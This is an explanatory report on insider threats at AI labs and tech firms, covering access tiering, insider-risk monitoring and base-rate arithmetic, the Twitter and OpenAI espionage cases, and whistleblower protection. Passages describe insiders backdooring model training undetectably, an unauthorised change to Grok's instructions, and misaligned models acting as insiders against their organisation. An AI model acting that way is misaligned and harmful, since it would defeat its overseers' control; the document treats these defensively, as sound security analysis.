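The nearest real case, at xAI in May 2025, was much cruder. The company's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing its review process. The change did not affect the weights, nobody has tied it to a government, and users noticed almost immediately. Still, the case shows that one person at a frontier lab could change what a chatbot told the public without a colleague's approval.

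Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its systems' answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all text passed between its internal systems, and this has already caught one rare, harmless fault. The check could reveal that an insider had swapped in a different model, but not that they had tampered with the training, because the approved weights would already contain the change. To detect such tampering, a lab needs trustworthy records of who altered the data and training code, and tests for hidden behaviour.

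Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. No public evidence contradicts that rating, but a successful backdoor would probably not leave any.

### What governments can get without an insider

Outsiders may be able to obtain some of the knowledge that labs guard without inside help. One way to copy a model's abilities is distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model on them. It requires an account and a lot of questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists illicit distillation among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and one of the cases involved its most powerful class of models.

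Ideas also spread openly, through publications and job changes. Eight Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and rivals built their businesses on it. By 2023 all eight had left Google, most of them to found or join other AI companies. If a government can get much of what it wants by reading papers, paying for an account and offering good salaries, making a lab's own researchers wait for permission may slow the lab more than the added secrecy is worth.

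The argument is strongest for older methods and for models already on sale. Distillation copies only the abilities that show up in a model's answers, and it usually produces a weaker imitation. The developer may also notice the unusual traffic and close the accounts. Papers appear when their authors choose to publish, and hiring takes time.

A government cannot use any of these routes to get a model the lab has not released or a method it discovered last month. They also offer little help in altering a model from within. An insider is worth the trouble mainly for those purposes, which involve a small part of what a lab owns. A lab that accepted the sceptics' point could let most of its engineers keep reading most of its code, and limit the inconvenient controls to new methods, unreleased weights and the systems that train them.

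## Limiting how many employees can reach sensitive material

Before a lab can strictly control new methods and unreleased weights, it has to decide which employees need access to them, for what purpose and for how long. In what security teams call access tiering, they sort material by sensitivity and let each employee reach only the tiers their job requires. Most of the people a government could recruit would then have little to give it, though tiering does not change anyone's reasons for helping.

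### How access tiering works

1. The company classifies its material. A lab might put the manual for a released model in the lowest tier and the weights of an unreleased one in the highest.
2. It matches jobs to tiers. A support worker needs some customers' account details but no training code.
3. An employee who needs something sensitive asks for it, giving a purpose and a time limit, such as one customer's chat for one hour to answer that customer's complaint.
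4. For the most sensitive actions, a second authorised person has to approve the request first. This is the two-person rule.
5. The system records who opened what, when and for which request, so that someone can later check the reason against the use.
6. When the employee changes jobs or leaves, the company withdraws the old access.

Ahmad Abouammo's job at Twitter gave him some reason to use Profile Viewer, so matching jobs to access tiers would probably not have kept him out. But requiring a stated purpose and a colleague's approval would have forced him to justify opening the same critic's record on seven different days. Ali Alzabarah may simply have kept an old permission, in which case revoking permissions that employees no longer needed might have been enough to stop him.

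The two-person rule depends on the second person's attention and judgment. Someone who approves fifty requests a day soon stops reading them, and an honest colleague can be fooled by a well-prepared lie. The fake evidence that Zoom's liaison in China allegedly used would probably have satisfied a hurried approver. The rule works better when the approver understands the work and the requester cannot choose the approver.

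### What Twitter's employees could reach

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, told a Senate committee that half the company could get into the live systems that held users' data (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2022). *Twitter Whistleblower* (2022), from Senator Hawley's office, puts the number at more than 4,000 engineers. Twitter had confronted Alzabarah six years earlier.

Zatko recalled that a user had been harassing Twitter executives, and one of them asked him whether the threat was real. An employee needed about ten minutes to find out who the user was, where they lived, their current location, their phone number and the other accounts they had tried to set up. The executive had a legitimate reason to ask, but an employee helping a foreign government could have run the same search.

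He traced the wide access to a failure at the first step of tiering, which is identifying the sensitive data. According to an internal study by Twitter's engineers, the company knew the reason for collection, intended use and deletion schedule for only about 20% of its data. Some of the rest turned out to contain phone numbers and addresses. Twitter couldn't restrict sensitive data it hadn't identified, so it gave engineers access to nearly everything.

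Many of the systems also kept no logs, according to The Record's *Twitter whistleblower testifies to Congress, calls for tech regulation reforms*. An engineer who accessed one of them directly, unlike Alzabarah, might have left no record.

Twitter rejected Zatko's testimony and said it had background checks, access controls and monitoring. But according to the law firm Colligan Law, Twitter did not dispute that thousands of employees could reach large amounts of user data. The claims Twitter did not dispute are the safest to rely on in Zatko's account.

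### The Federal Trade Commission's order

In 2011, after hackers got into Twitter's internal systems, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the company to run a security programme and have outside professionals assess it every two years. Zatko told the senators that the FTC was "letting companies grade their own homework". The order was in force throughout the Saudi operation, so a general duty to protect user data, with regular inspections, did not stop either employee.

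The 2022 order also arose separately from the Saudi case. The FTC accused Twitter of targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security. Twitter paid $150 million and said it had agreed with the FTC on changes to its operations. But the new terms did address employee access.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Twitter to put access controls on every database of users' private information and every tool that opens their accounts. It must also monitor its systems for unauthorised attempts to view, change or remove that information. Staff who handle the information need yearly training and must promise in writing to respect the limits on its use. A senior officer, or a team of no more than five, is responsible for decisions to collect, use or give access to it.

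Outside assessors must check the programme after the first year and then every two years for 20 years, and they may not rely mainly on management's word. That partly answers Zatko's complaint. But the required safeguards don't include a cap on how many employees have access or a second approver for individual lookups. Twitter could probably comply and still let a thousand people open a critic's record, as long as it documented a reason for each person's access.

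Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, soon after the order, and within two weeks the executives in charge of privacy, information security and compliance had resigned. After the mass layoffs, unnamed people told Fortune (2022) that the staff who checked access to user data were "simply not there anymore".

In February 2024 Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote to Congress that Musk had told staff to give outside journalists full access to Twitter's internal records. She wrote that long-serving security employees had instead looked things up for the journalists. Access limits can therefore depend on a few employees being willing to refuse the owner.

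Twitter, now called X, says it has since complied with the FTC's order. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) reports that the consulting firm FTI found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. EY, the previous assessor, had resigned in early 2023. X has a reason to present the assessment favourably because it wants the FTC to end the order, but the FTC approved the assessor.

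X complains that the order has cost it nearly $17 million. Three senators who oppose the petition put the cost at about $4.25 million a year and compare it with the $44 billion Musk paid for the company (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The petition was still undecided when they wrote in July 2026. X also argues that the order takes engineers away from AI work at related companies, including its parent, xAI. The order covers X and the businesses X controls, so it does not obviously apply to xAI's own models and research.

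### TikTok's separate store of US data

TikTok tried a more drastic form of tiering. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, had engineers in China whom the government there could pressure. Under a $1.5 billion plan called Project Texas, TikTok was to keep Americans' data on servers run by the US company Oracle. Employees would be split into two groups, and access would depend more on a person's group than on their job title.

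The US Justice Department argued in July 2024 that restricted data had passed through the boundary. TikTok's employees used a ByteDance work tool called Lark, much as other companies use Slack. According to the department's court filing, quoted by Complete Music Update (2024), they had sent each other "significant amounts of restricted US user data" on Lark to deal with operational problems. The messages ended up on servers in China, where ByteDance employees could read them. These were allegations in a lawsuit that TikTok was fighting. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department says TikTok collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion* (2024) reported that the department used them to explain why it considered Project Texas inadequate.

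If the allegation is right, the leak didn't require a spy, only an employee who pasted data into a chat because that was the quickest way to get a colleague's help fixing a fault. The Justice Department also accused TikTok of being able to collect bulk information on users based on their views on gun control, abortion or religion, and described an internal search tool in Lark, according to ABC News' *Justice Dept. claims TikTok collected US user views on issues like abortion*.

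Progress was also hard to follow from outside. TikTok said it had completed the secure environment in January 2023. In April 2024 a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was still isolating US users' data inside that environment, and gave no completion date. A lab could make the same mistake by announcing a restricted repository while leaving its research notes in Slack channels that every employee can read.

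All of this describes TikTok before January 2026, when a joint venture in which ByteDance holds only a minority took over its US business.

### The arithmetic of fewer people

Suppose each employee with access has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being some government's agent, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people is an agent is (1 − 1/5,000) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one agent is whatever remains:

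P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ

This comes to 63% for 5,000 people and 1% for 50. Nobody knows the real rate, but at any low rate, shrinking the group to a hundredth of its size greatly reduces the risk.

However, recruiters target employees who have the access they need. Bader Binasaker wanted particular users' details and cultivated employees who could look them up. If a government spends the same effort on 50 people that it would otherwise have spread over 5,000, each of the 50 might have a 1 in 50 chance of being an agent, and limiting access would not have reduced the expected number of agents who have it.

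| People with access | Chance that each is an agent | At least one agent | At least two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 64% | 26% |

The truth probably lies between the last two rows. A government cannot always find out who the 50 are, and some of them will refuse any offer. The more of them it contacts, the more likely one is to report the approach. The company can also afford to interview, train and support 50 people properly, which it could not do for 5,000.

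The last column helps show why a second approver is useful. Even in the bottom row, where the smaller group gives no benefit, the chance of two agents is well under half the chance of one. The two would also have to be paired on the same request. If the system picks the approver at random, an agent who makes one request has only about a 1 in 50 chance of getting another agent. This assumes that the honest approvers do their job and that the two agents are independent. Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker, so real agents may come in pairs more often than the formula implies.

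A small group is also likely to contain the people with the widest powers, because somebody has to run the permission system, repair the storage and restore deleted files. An administrator who can grant access to others may be able to grant it to themselves, or switch off the log. If five of the 50 are such administrators, a government needs only one of them, and the other 45 matter much less. A lab should therefore apply the two-person rule to changes in the permission system before it addresses the risk of researchers reading each other's notes.

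### Compartments at the labs

| Lab | What it has in place | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate code repositories, with strict access controls, for much of its most sensitive work | The company |
| OpenAI | "Tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms | Press |
| Meta | A building in Menlo Park for its Superintelligence Lab, closed to other staff | Press |
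| Anthropic | Strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring | The company |

The press reports in the table come from a Financial Times investigation, which cites a person familiar with each company's plans. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the investigation. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building. Anthropic's description comes from a general statement it gave to the Financial Times. OpenAI described its repositories to Reuters, and one of Reuters' unnamed sources partly supported that description.

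None of these descriptions includes the number of people inside each compartment, which an outsider would need in order to judge how tightly access is limited. "Strict access controls" could mean that 30 people have access or that 800 do.

Physical and digital barriers protect different things, since a closed building does not stop someone outside from opening a file over the network, and a locked repository does not keep a microphone out of a meeting room. The engineer charged in the OpenAI case was not authorised to enter the executives' conference room, but a camera recorded him inside. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers said the case showed AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. A door that opened only for authorised badges might have done more to protect that room than any new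 rule.

### Why research is harder to divide than customer records

A customer lookup tool is fairly easy to tier because each use has an obvious reason. When a user complains, the complaint gets a number, and the tool can open only that user's account until the complaint is closed. If an employee requests an account with no complaint attached, the system can refuse without needing any information about the user. This doesn't hinder most support workers, who don't need to browse accounts.

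Researchers often need to browse. Someone investigating why a training run has become unstable may not know whether the answer is in the data, the code or another team's failed experiment. She can't ask for a specific document if she doesn't know it exists. Her manager can't easily judge her request either, because good ideas often come from material that looked irrelevant.

Sensitive information is also harder to identify at an AI lab than at a social media firm. A phone number is sensitive wherever it appears, but a training method may consist of twelve ordinary choices that are each harmless to reveal and work only in combination. A lab that classifies documents one by one will put all twelve in a low tier. If it notices the problem and restricts all twelve, it may shut out half its researchers.

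A lab can still limit who knows some details. Most engineers can work on shared tools without knowing the next model's exact data mixture, the settings of its main training run or the results that led to those choices. Researchers can often test an idea on a small model, then hand it to a smaller team to try on the large one. Information then flows more freely to that team than from it. One drawback is that researchers outside the team will not always learn why an idea failed at scale.

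### What tighter access costs in speed

People who object to tighter access say a slower lab will lose to its rivals, a view that former OpenAI researcher Will DePue attributed to AI leaders. AsiaOne notes that extra layers of security can delay work on new models. A researcher who waits a day for each of three permissions loses three days, and may not ask next time.

Good measurements are scarce. X's $17 million is a rare published figure, but it covers compliance at a social media company and is weak evidence about research. OpenAI's reported transfer of a quarter of its production engineers to security suggests that adding controls late can take a lot of engineering work. Results from Anthropic's prototype isolated environments would be better evidence about speed than opinions are.

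The Manhattan Project offers some older evidence both for and against limiting access. General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own task required. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on more openness, and the scientists discussed each other's problems at a regular colloquium. Richard Feynman recalled that a computing team there solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after learning what the work was for. The team had also changed its methods, so openness may explain only part of the speedup. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the same laboratory, was passing the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter limits might not have stopped him, since his own job included work on that design.

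Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a foreign competitor, a full theft of its methods would wipe out that lead, and tiering slows its research by 5%, or about 18 days a year. Tiering makes up for this delay if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by ten percentage points, because 18 days is about a tenth of six months. If tiering slows research by only 1%, a two-point reduction is enough. These figures are invented, and a real theft would rarely be complete, but they suggest that a light restriction on a few secrets is much easier to justify than a heavy one on everything.

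The calculation also wrongly treats the lab's interests and its country's as the same. The lab loses the 18 days to American rivals as well as foreign ones, and it bears that loss alone, whereas a theft would also harm those rivals, the government and everyone else. A lab that thinks only about its own position will therefore tier access less than its government would like, even if its executives take espionage seriously. Common rules for all the leading labs would remove part of the lab's disadvantage.

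### AI tools that use an employee's permissions

Overly broad permissions often did little harm in the past because people read slowly. An engineer with permission to read 100,000 files might open a few hundred in a year. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, can search all 100,000 in an afternoon. A lab therefore has to judge an access tier by everything its members' tools could find, including files that no person would have read.

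Coding agents often work with the credentials of the employee who started them. As Plumb explains, GitHub lets a company limit an application to chosen repositories and give it access that expires after an hour. But these permissions cover a whole repository, so a lab that keeps most of its code in one repository cannot use them to restrict an agent to certain folders. The lab can require a colleague to review the agent's changes before they take effect, which protects the code from tampering but doesn't limit what the agent reads.

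Agents can also move material from one tier to another. An employee cleared for an unreleased model might ask an agent to summarise the week's problems for a wider team, and the summary could include a detail the team should not have. This would repeat the Lark problem, but faster and without anyone deciding to paste anything. Search tools have a related weakness if they run under their own account, which can read everything. The tool then has to check each user's permissions before it answers, and a mistake in that check exposes every tier at once.

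Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, advised companies to start by checking what an AI agent's credential actually gives it access to. He recommended giving agents their own identities, with short-lived credentials and the narrowest permissions possible. For a lab, this would mean that an agent fixing a fault in the billing system could not read the training code, even if the engineer who started it could. Avakian also suggested that code that needs different levels of protection may not belong in the same repository.

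*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that organisations should treat the models themselves as possible insiders. A model may have authorised access to files and networks and may act against its organisation's wishes, but most existing rules on insiders refer to "a person". The paper is about US government agencies and models whose goals differ from what their developers intended, and it cautions that bad behaviour in artificial tests does not establish that a model will behave that way at work. But the argument also applies to a lab whose model a foreign government has altered. That model would be working for the government with its users' permissions, and the government would not have had to recruit any of those users.

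AI agents could also reduce human access. If an agent could repair a storage fault without showing anyone the stored conversations, engineers would have one less reason to read them. The lab would then have to guard the agent's instructions and credentials, and put both under the two-person rule. The requester's own agent could not serve as the second approver.

If 50 people have top-tier access and each runs 20 agents with that access, the top tier also includes 1,000 agents that are not on the staff list. A lab could keep most of these agents out of the top tier by giving each one only the access its task requires.

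## Detecting misuse and responding before the insider leaves

Limiting access reduces the number of employees a government could usefully recruit, but those who keep access can still misuse it. Insider-risk monitoring, the review of employees' use of systems and premises for signs of misuse, takes more than keeping records. Twitter had logs of Alzabarah's lookups for more than six months before it confronted him, and the first warning came from outside the company.

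### How monitoring works

1. The company's systems log each sensitive action: who opened which account or file, when, on what device and for what stated reason, and whether a copy went to a personal account or a USB stick. Badge readers and cameras do the same for rooms.
2. Software estimates what is normal for each role by comparing employees with their own past months and with colleagues in the same job. A support worker may open 40 customer accounts a day, and a reliability engineer none all year.
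3. The software raises an alert when someone breaks a fixed rule, such as opening an account without a complaint number, or departs far enough from the norm, for instance by downloading ten times as much as last month.
4. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new project or a colleague's sick leave. If there isn't one, a small group from security, legal and human resources decides whether to investigate.

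The analysts who monitor staff access are insiders too. They can see what everyone else reads and which alerts are open, so a government would want to recruit one. Someone outside their team should review their searches.

Alzabarah's lookups should have been easy to flag, because a reliability engineer had no work reason to open dissidents' accounts. He first opened @mujtahidd's record on 21 May 2015. An alert for any reliability engineer who opened an individual's record would have flagged him that day, 195 days before Twitter confronted him. Even a crude limit of 1,000 lookups a day would have flagged the 5,500 he allegedly made on 14 June, 171 days before the confrontation. Engineers may occasionally need a user's record to trace a fault, but each such lookup should match a fault report.

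Abouammo would have been harder to catch, since his job sometimes involved looking up accounts. His seven days of visits to one critic's record might have stood out only if Twitter had counted repeat visits to the same account. A platform could also mark the accounts of people at special risk and review every lookup of those accounts, though the list would be valuable to a hostile government.

### Why a researcher's reading is harder to judge

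Suppose a researcher at a lab wants to know why a training run keeps failing. In one week she opens 400 files from six projects, most of them for the first time, and her AI agent searches another 90,000. An engineer collecting methods for a foreign government might leave almost the same access log. Comparing the researcher's activity with her colleagues' doesn't help much, because they all work on different problems that change every month.

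A lab can learn more by tracking where material goes than by tracking who reads it. According to Linwei Ding's 2024 indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that he had uploaded files to a personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google had missed about a year of earlier uploads made through the Notes application. It found them in January 2024, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. The FBI searched his home the day before his one-way flight to China.

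So Google's monitoring did work, but about eighteen months after the copying began, and the first interview ended with a promise.

Software could perhaps have flagged the questions the OpenAI engineer allegedly asked a work tool about executives' meetings, but a new executive assistant might ask the same questions. Gioino reports that OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether the prompts had alerted it before staff found the recorder.

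### Fifty innocent people for two agents

Even a very good detector will mostly flag innocent people when agents are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom work for a foreign government. Its software flags 90% of agents and 1% of everyone else.

Agents flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

Innocent people flagged: 4,998 × 0.01 ≈ 50

Share of alerts that are right: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) ≈ 3.5%

| Version of the example | Innocent people flagged | Agents flagged | Alerts that are right |
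|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| The software catches every agent | 50 | 2 | 3.8% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 5 | 1.8 | 26% |
| The lab monitors only the 50 people with the most sensitive access, including both agents | 0.5 | 1.8 | 79% |

Catching more agents barely improves the accuracy of the alerts. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and so does monitoring only a small group that a government would want to recruit from. Access tiering therefore makes monitoring more accurate, as well as limiting what an agent can reach. The last row is optimistic, however, because this monitoring would miss any agent outside the 50.

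The period that a false-alarm rate covers also matters. If the software wrongly flags a random 1% of honest staff each month, about 570 of them, or more than one in nine, will face at least one alert within a year.

An alert of this kind justifies checking a few records, but it is a poor reason to suspend anyone. The analyst can first look for a fault report or project that explains the activity, without learning the employee's name or contacting a manager. Suppose this check clears 95% of the innocent people and 10% of the agents. About 2.5 innocent people and 1.6 agents remain, so agents account for roughly 39% of the remaining alerts. An interview is then reasonable, though the employee is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

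A tolerable compromise is for a lab to keep the alerts it clears for a fixed period, out of sight of the employee's managers. If it deletes them at once, it may miss an agent who sets off one minor alert every few months, but if it keeps them forever, an honest researcher with unusual habits will slowly build up a file that looks suspicious.

### How well detectors perform in research

The detector in the example performs close to what researchers have measured. *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, 2020) reported a system that caught up to 85% of malicious insiders with a false-alarm rate of 0.78%. At its fastest, it raised an alert 14 minutes after the first malicious act. At those rates, a company with two agents among 5,000 staff would flag about 39 innocent people and an average of 1.7 agents, so about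 4% of the people flagged would be agents.

The researchers used simulated data from Carnegie Mellon University, which much of this field relies on. One widely used version has 99 malicious insiders among 2,000 employees, or about one in twenty. At that rate, 85% of the same detector's alerts would be right. A lab that reads only the headline accuracy in such research could badly overestimate how well the software will work on its own staff. The simulated insiders also follow a handful of scripts that a patient agent with help from an intelligence service would not follow.

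*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator et al., 2013) describes a system that analysed about 5.5 million actions a day by some 5,500 people at a company, after a separate team had inserted staged misuse into the data. Among the 50 user-days (one person's activity on one day) that the system ranked most suspicious, misuse was 65 times as common as in a random sample. That is a large improvement, but if only one user-day in 5,000 were malicious, the same 65-fold increase would mean that just 1.3% of the top-ranked user-days were malicious.

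That experiment is old, and nobody has published a comparable test on researchers at a frontier lab, where people read more widely and use AI agents. Real state-placed insiders are also too few to train a detector on. Better models may be able to determine from a project's history whether a file was relevant to it, which could reduce false alarms considerably. But a lab would have to measure the reduction on its own staff, for example by asking a few trusted employees to stage thefts.

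### Two timelines

| | Twitter, 2015 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known sign in company records | 21 May: Alzabarah opened @mujtahidd's record | 17 August: the engineer allegedly began asking a work tool about meeting rooms |
| What alerted the company | A warning from Western intelligence officials late in the year | Staff found a recorder on 30 September |
| First step the suspect could notice | 2 December: managers accused him | Around 5 October: security took a second recorder from his bag |
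| Outcome | Flew to Saudi Arabia on 3 December | Arrested on 9 October, three days before his booked flight |

Intelligence officials told Twitter that the Saudi government was grooming Alzabarah to spy on users, according to *Saudis' Image Makers* (2018), a New York Times investigation by Benner, Mazzetti and colleagues. On 2 December managers accused him of looking up thousands of users, took his laptop, put him on leave and escorted him out of the building.

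BuzzFeed News reconstructed the rest of that day from the FBI's affidavit. At 5:17 p.m. Alzabarah phoned a contact, who picked him up about two hours later. From the car they called Binasaker three times in eleven minutes, then tried the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles three times. The consul general called back shortly after midnight. By morning Alzabarah, his wife and his daughter were leaving the country, and he resigned by email on the way, according to the Department of Justice.

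The FBI already had him under surveillance, Courthouse News reported from Abouammo's trial, but he slipped away from the agents and took an Uber to the airport (Eslinger, *Ex-Twitter Worker's Co-defendant Slipped FBI, Jury Told*, 2022). So Twitter's mistake was giving a man with powerful friends an evening's notice when nobody was ready to arrest him, not simply failing to involve the FBI.

OpenAI and the FBI kept quiet for longer. The conference room had no camera when the recorder was planted. One was added later, and it filmed the engineer there on 5 October. OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the device came from and which employee had planted it, and had referred the matter to the FBI (ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026).

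Taking the recorder from the engineer's bag could have ruined this plan. He reported the bag lost, collected it around noon the next day, and wrote to the company that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash, headphones and other items. He did not list the recorder. If it was his, he now had good reason to think that OpenAI knew, and he was free for another three days. The recorder was strong evidence, but photographing it and putting it back might have been safer.

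The arrest came in time partly because the evidence was physical. Staff can see a recorder behind a television, and hiding one to intercept conversations is a crime in itself. Misusing a valid login is less clearly a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a database for an improper reason had not broken the main federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. The federal appeals court that covers California had read the law similarly since 2012. Prosecutors may therefore need proof of payment or foreign direction before they can arrest someone over lookups, and gathering that proof can take months.

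### Chat records as evidence

Chatbot prompts matter in the OpenAI case because the first recorder yielded so little evidence. OpenAI copied its memory card, but investigators could not recover or decrypt any of the files. Camera footage showed the engineer near the room on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on the day the device was allegedly put there. That evidence is weaker if he or his friends worked nearby, and a fair investigation would count how many other employees were filmed there as often.

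The prompts from the account linked to his wife are more specific, because some included the device's hardware identifier, but prosecutors have not charged her. Her account shared internet addresses with his, as a married couple's accounts easily might.

An AI lab investigating an employee may also run the chatbot that employee uses. It can reasonably search the prompts staff send to work tools if it has told them that it may. A personal account is different because it might include medical questions, or messages to a lawyer about the investigation itself. But OpenAI's rules for ordinary users let authorised staff read chats to investigate a security incident, so a lab with similar rules could open a suspect's private conversations, or his wife's, without asking a court.

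A lab would do better to treat the account like any other customer's. US law lets the authorities require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for a warrant. That protects the evidence even if the user deletes the chats, and leaves a judge to decide who reads them. An exception makes sense if someone is in immediate danger and a second person outside the security team approves.

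Searching every customer's chats for similar prompts would be much worse. A hobbyist who wants a recorder with live listening and an encrypted card is probably building a baby monitor or recording birds. The base-rate problem is far more severe among hundreds of millions of users than among 5,000 staff. Such a search would also give investigators the same power to search across accounts that a foreign government wants from an insider.

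Evidence from a lab is also difficult to share with the defence. Constantin reported that the trial judge feared the engineer's lawyers were not getting everything they should, and that prosecutors objected to the lawyers' plan to review evidence with Anthropic's Claude. Some of that evidence may be confidential OpenAI discussions, and Anthropic is OpenAI's competitor. A lab that wants a prosecution has to accept that the accused will see some of the information it was trying to protect.

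### What to do between suspicion and arrest

A lab should first preserve evidence without alerting the suspect. It can copy its own access logs, badge records and camera footage before anyone touches the employee's laptop. It may never obtain the employee's messages to a handler. At Abouammo's trial, an FBI agent admitted that she had found no direct transfer of user data in his emails and texts, according to the Daily Journal's *FBI agent appears to undercut case against accused Twitter spy* (2022). That made Twitter's logs more important.

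The lab should call the FBI once it has found no innocent explanation and has some sign of a foreign government's involvement, a planned departure or access to its most valuable material. Calling about all 52 people in the base-rate example would waste the FBI's time and could ruin innocent people's careers, but waiting for certainty would probably mean calling after the insider has left the country. An early, tentative call is easier if the lab's security chief already knows someone at the local FBI office.

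When to suspend access depends on what the suspect can reach:

- **User conversations.** Each extra day may expose another critic, so the lab should cut access almost at once. It can disguise this by withdrawing the lookup tool from the whole team for "maintenance".
- **Model weights.** The lab can block large transfers and access to the weights for a whole group, again without naming anyone.
- **Algorithmic secrets.** The suspect already knows what he knows, and a few more days add little unless he is about to join a new project.
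- **Executives' plans.** The executives can meet somewhere else.

OpenAI's case mostly fell into the last category, so leaving the engineer in place for nine days may have done it little harm. Twitter could have quietly withdrawn Alzabarah's access to user records and kept him in the office while the FBI decided what to do.

A company can't detain an employee or take away a passport, so managers should agree with investigators on when to openly suspend or interview a suspect. If the authorities find no grounds for an arrest, the company may still have to dismiss the person, even though they could then leave the country, because protecting users now matters more than protecting the case.

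### Whom to warn

On 11 December 2015, nine days after the confrontation, Twitter warned the owners of a few dozen accounts that state-sponsored actors might have targeted them. The New York Times later connected those warnings to Alzabarah. The notices did not mention an employee, and they reached only a small fraction of the roughly 6,000 people he had allegedly looked up.

Omar Abdulaziz said the closest thing he received to a warning was the February 2016 email about a "bug". Twitter announced a real fault in its password recovery system that day, saying it might have exposed the details of fewer than 10,000 users. So the email may have been unrelated to Alzabarah, in which case Twitter never told Abdulaziz that an employee had looked him up.

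In a useful warning, the company would tell the user which details the insider saw and when, and that a government may have them. A critic who learns that an official has her phone number can change it, move, or tell her family to be careful. Vague wording about a bug gives her no reason to do any of this. The company also has to consider how it sends the warning, because an email from Twitter on a phone in Riyadh could incriminate the phone's owner.

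Investigators may ask the company to delay telling users about a breach so that the suspect doesn't find out. A few days may be reasonable if the company has already cut his access, but a delay of weeks puts users at risk to help a prosecution. European data protection law, in force since 2018, normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. The company must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

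A chatbot company can identify the affected account holders in the same way, from the log of which conversations the insider opened. But conversations can also mention other people. If an insider read the asylum statement of the former town clerk in Leipzig, the company could warn her but would have no address for her brother, who may be in more danger than she is. The warning should tell her that the insider read the contents of her messages, so that she can alert him.

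When a secret is stolen, the lab has no such list of victims. If a training method leaks, the people it eventually harms may be customers of a rival, or targets of a weapon that does not exist yet. The lab can tell its government, and probably other labs that use similar methods. If weights are stolen, it should also tell cloud companies, which might notice someone running the model. If meetings are recorded, the lab may be able to identify some of the victims. OpenAI, for example, could probably identify at least some of the outsiders whose words its engineer allegedly recorded.

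### Reporting channels and whistleblowers

Colleagues can notice things that logs don't record, such as a sudden interest in someone else's project or a frightening call from home. At Twitter they had little chance to learn which signs mattered. A former executive told BuzzFeed News that after Alzabarah fled, the general counsel told at least one executive never to talk about it. Most staff never heard about it.

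A lab needs a way for employees to report recruitment approaches, including embarrassing ones. Promising leniency for early disclosure would let off a few people who behaved badly, but it would remove much of a handler's power to blackmail someone over a gift or one indiscreet answer.

Monitoring can also silence people who want to report the lab itself. An employee who believes that a model is unsafe may read documents outside her own project, save copies and contact a regulator or journalist. In the monitoring logs, this activity looks much like a spy's. If she expects an alert, she may never gather the evidence, and managers who want to silence her can call her an insider risk.

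OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 is a disputed example. He said a major reason was a memo he had sent to board members, warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign theft. OpenAI said it dismissed him for a leak, citing a document he had shared with outside researchers, and denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Whoever is right, an employee who saw this might hesitate to write a similar memo.

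California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them, and forbids retaliation. The reporting page offers little anonymity if the security team can see who opened it. A lab should not monitor visits to that page or staff contact with lawyers and regulators, and it should require approval from someone independent of management before investigating anyone who has complained.

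The channel could also accept a pointer to a file, so that the employee doesn't have to copy it. An independent reviewer would then open the original. This would protect honest whistleblowers from looking like thieves and make it harder for a real thief to claim afterwards that he was only collecting evidence of wrongdoing.

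## Staff location, vetting and nationality

Monitoring can catch an employee whom a lab has already trusted, but the public debate after the OpenAI engineer's arrest in October 2026 was about whom labs should trust in the first place. Much of it concerned foreign nationals. The debate often confuses where employees work, which governments can pressure them, and what nationality they hold.

### Why a passport is a poor guide to pressure

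These four employees of an American lab are invented:

| Employee | Works in | Citizenship | Who could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support engineer | Shanghai | Canadian | The Chinese police, in person |
| Researcher | San Francisco | American | Saudi Arabia, where her father lives |
| Researcher | London | Chinese | China, through his passport and any visit, though his close family all live in Britain |
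| Administrator | Seattle | American | Any government willing to pay his gambling debts |

Closing the Shanghai office would remove only the risk from the support engineer. Employing only US citizens would also remove the risk from the London researcher, but the lab would keep the two Americans, one of whom has a father the Saudi police could arrest.

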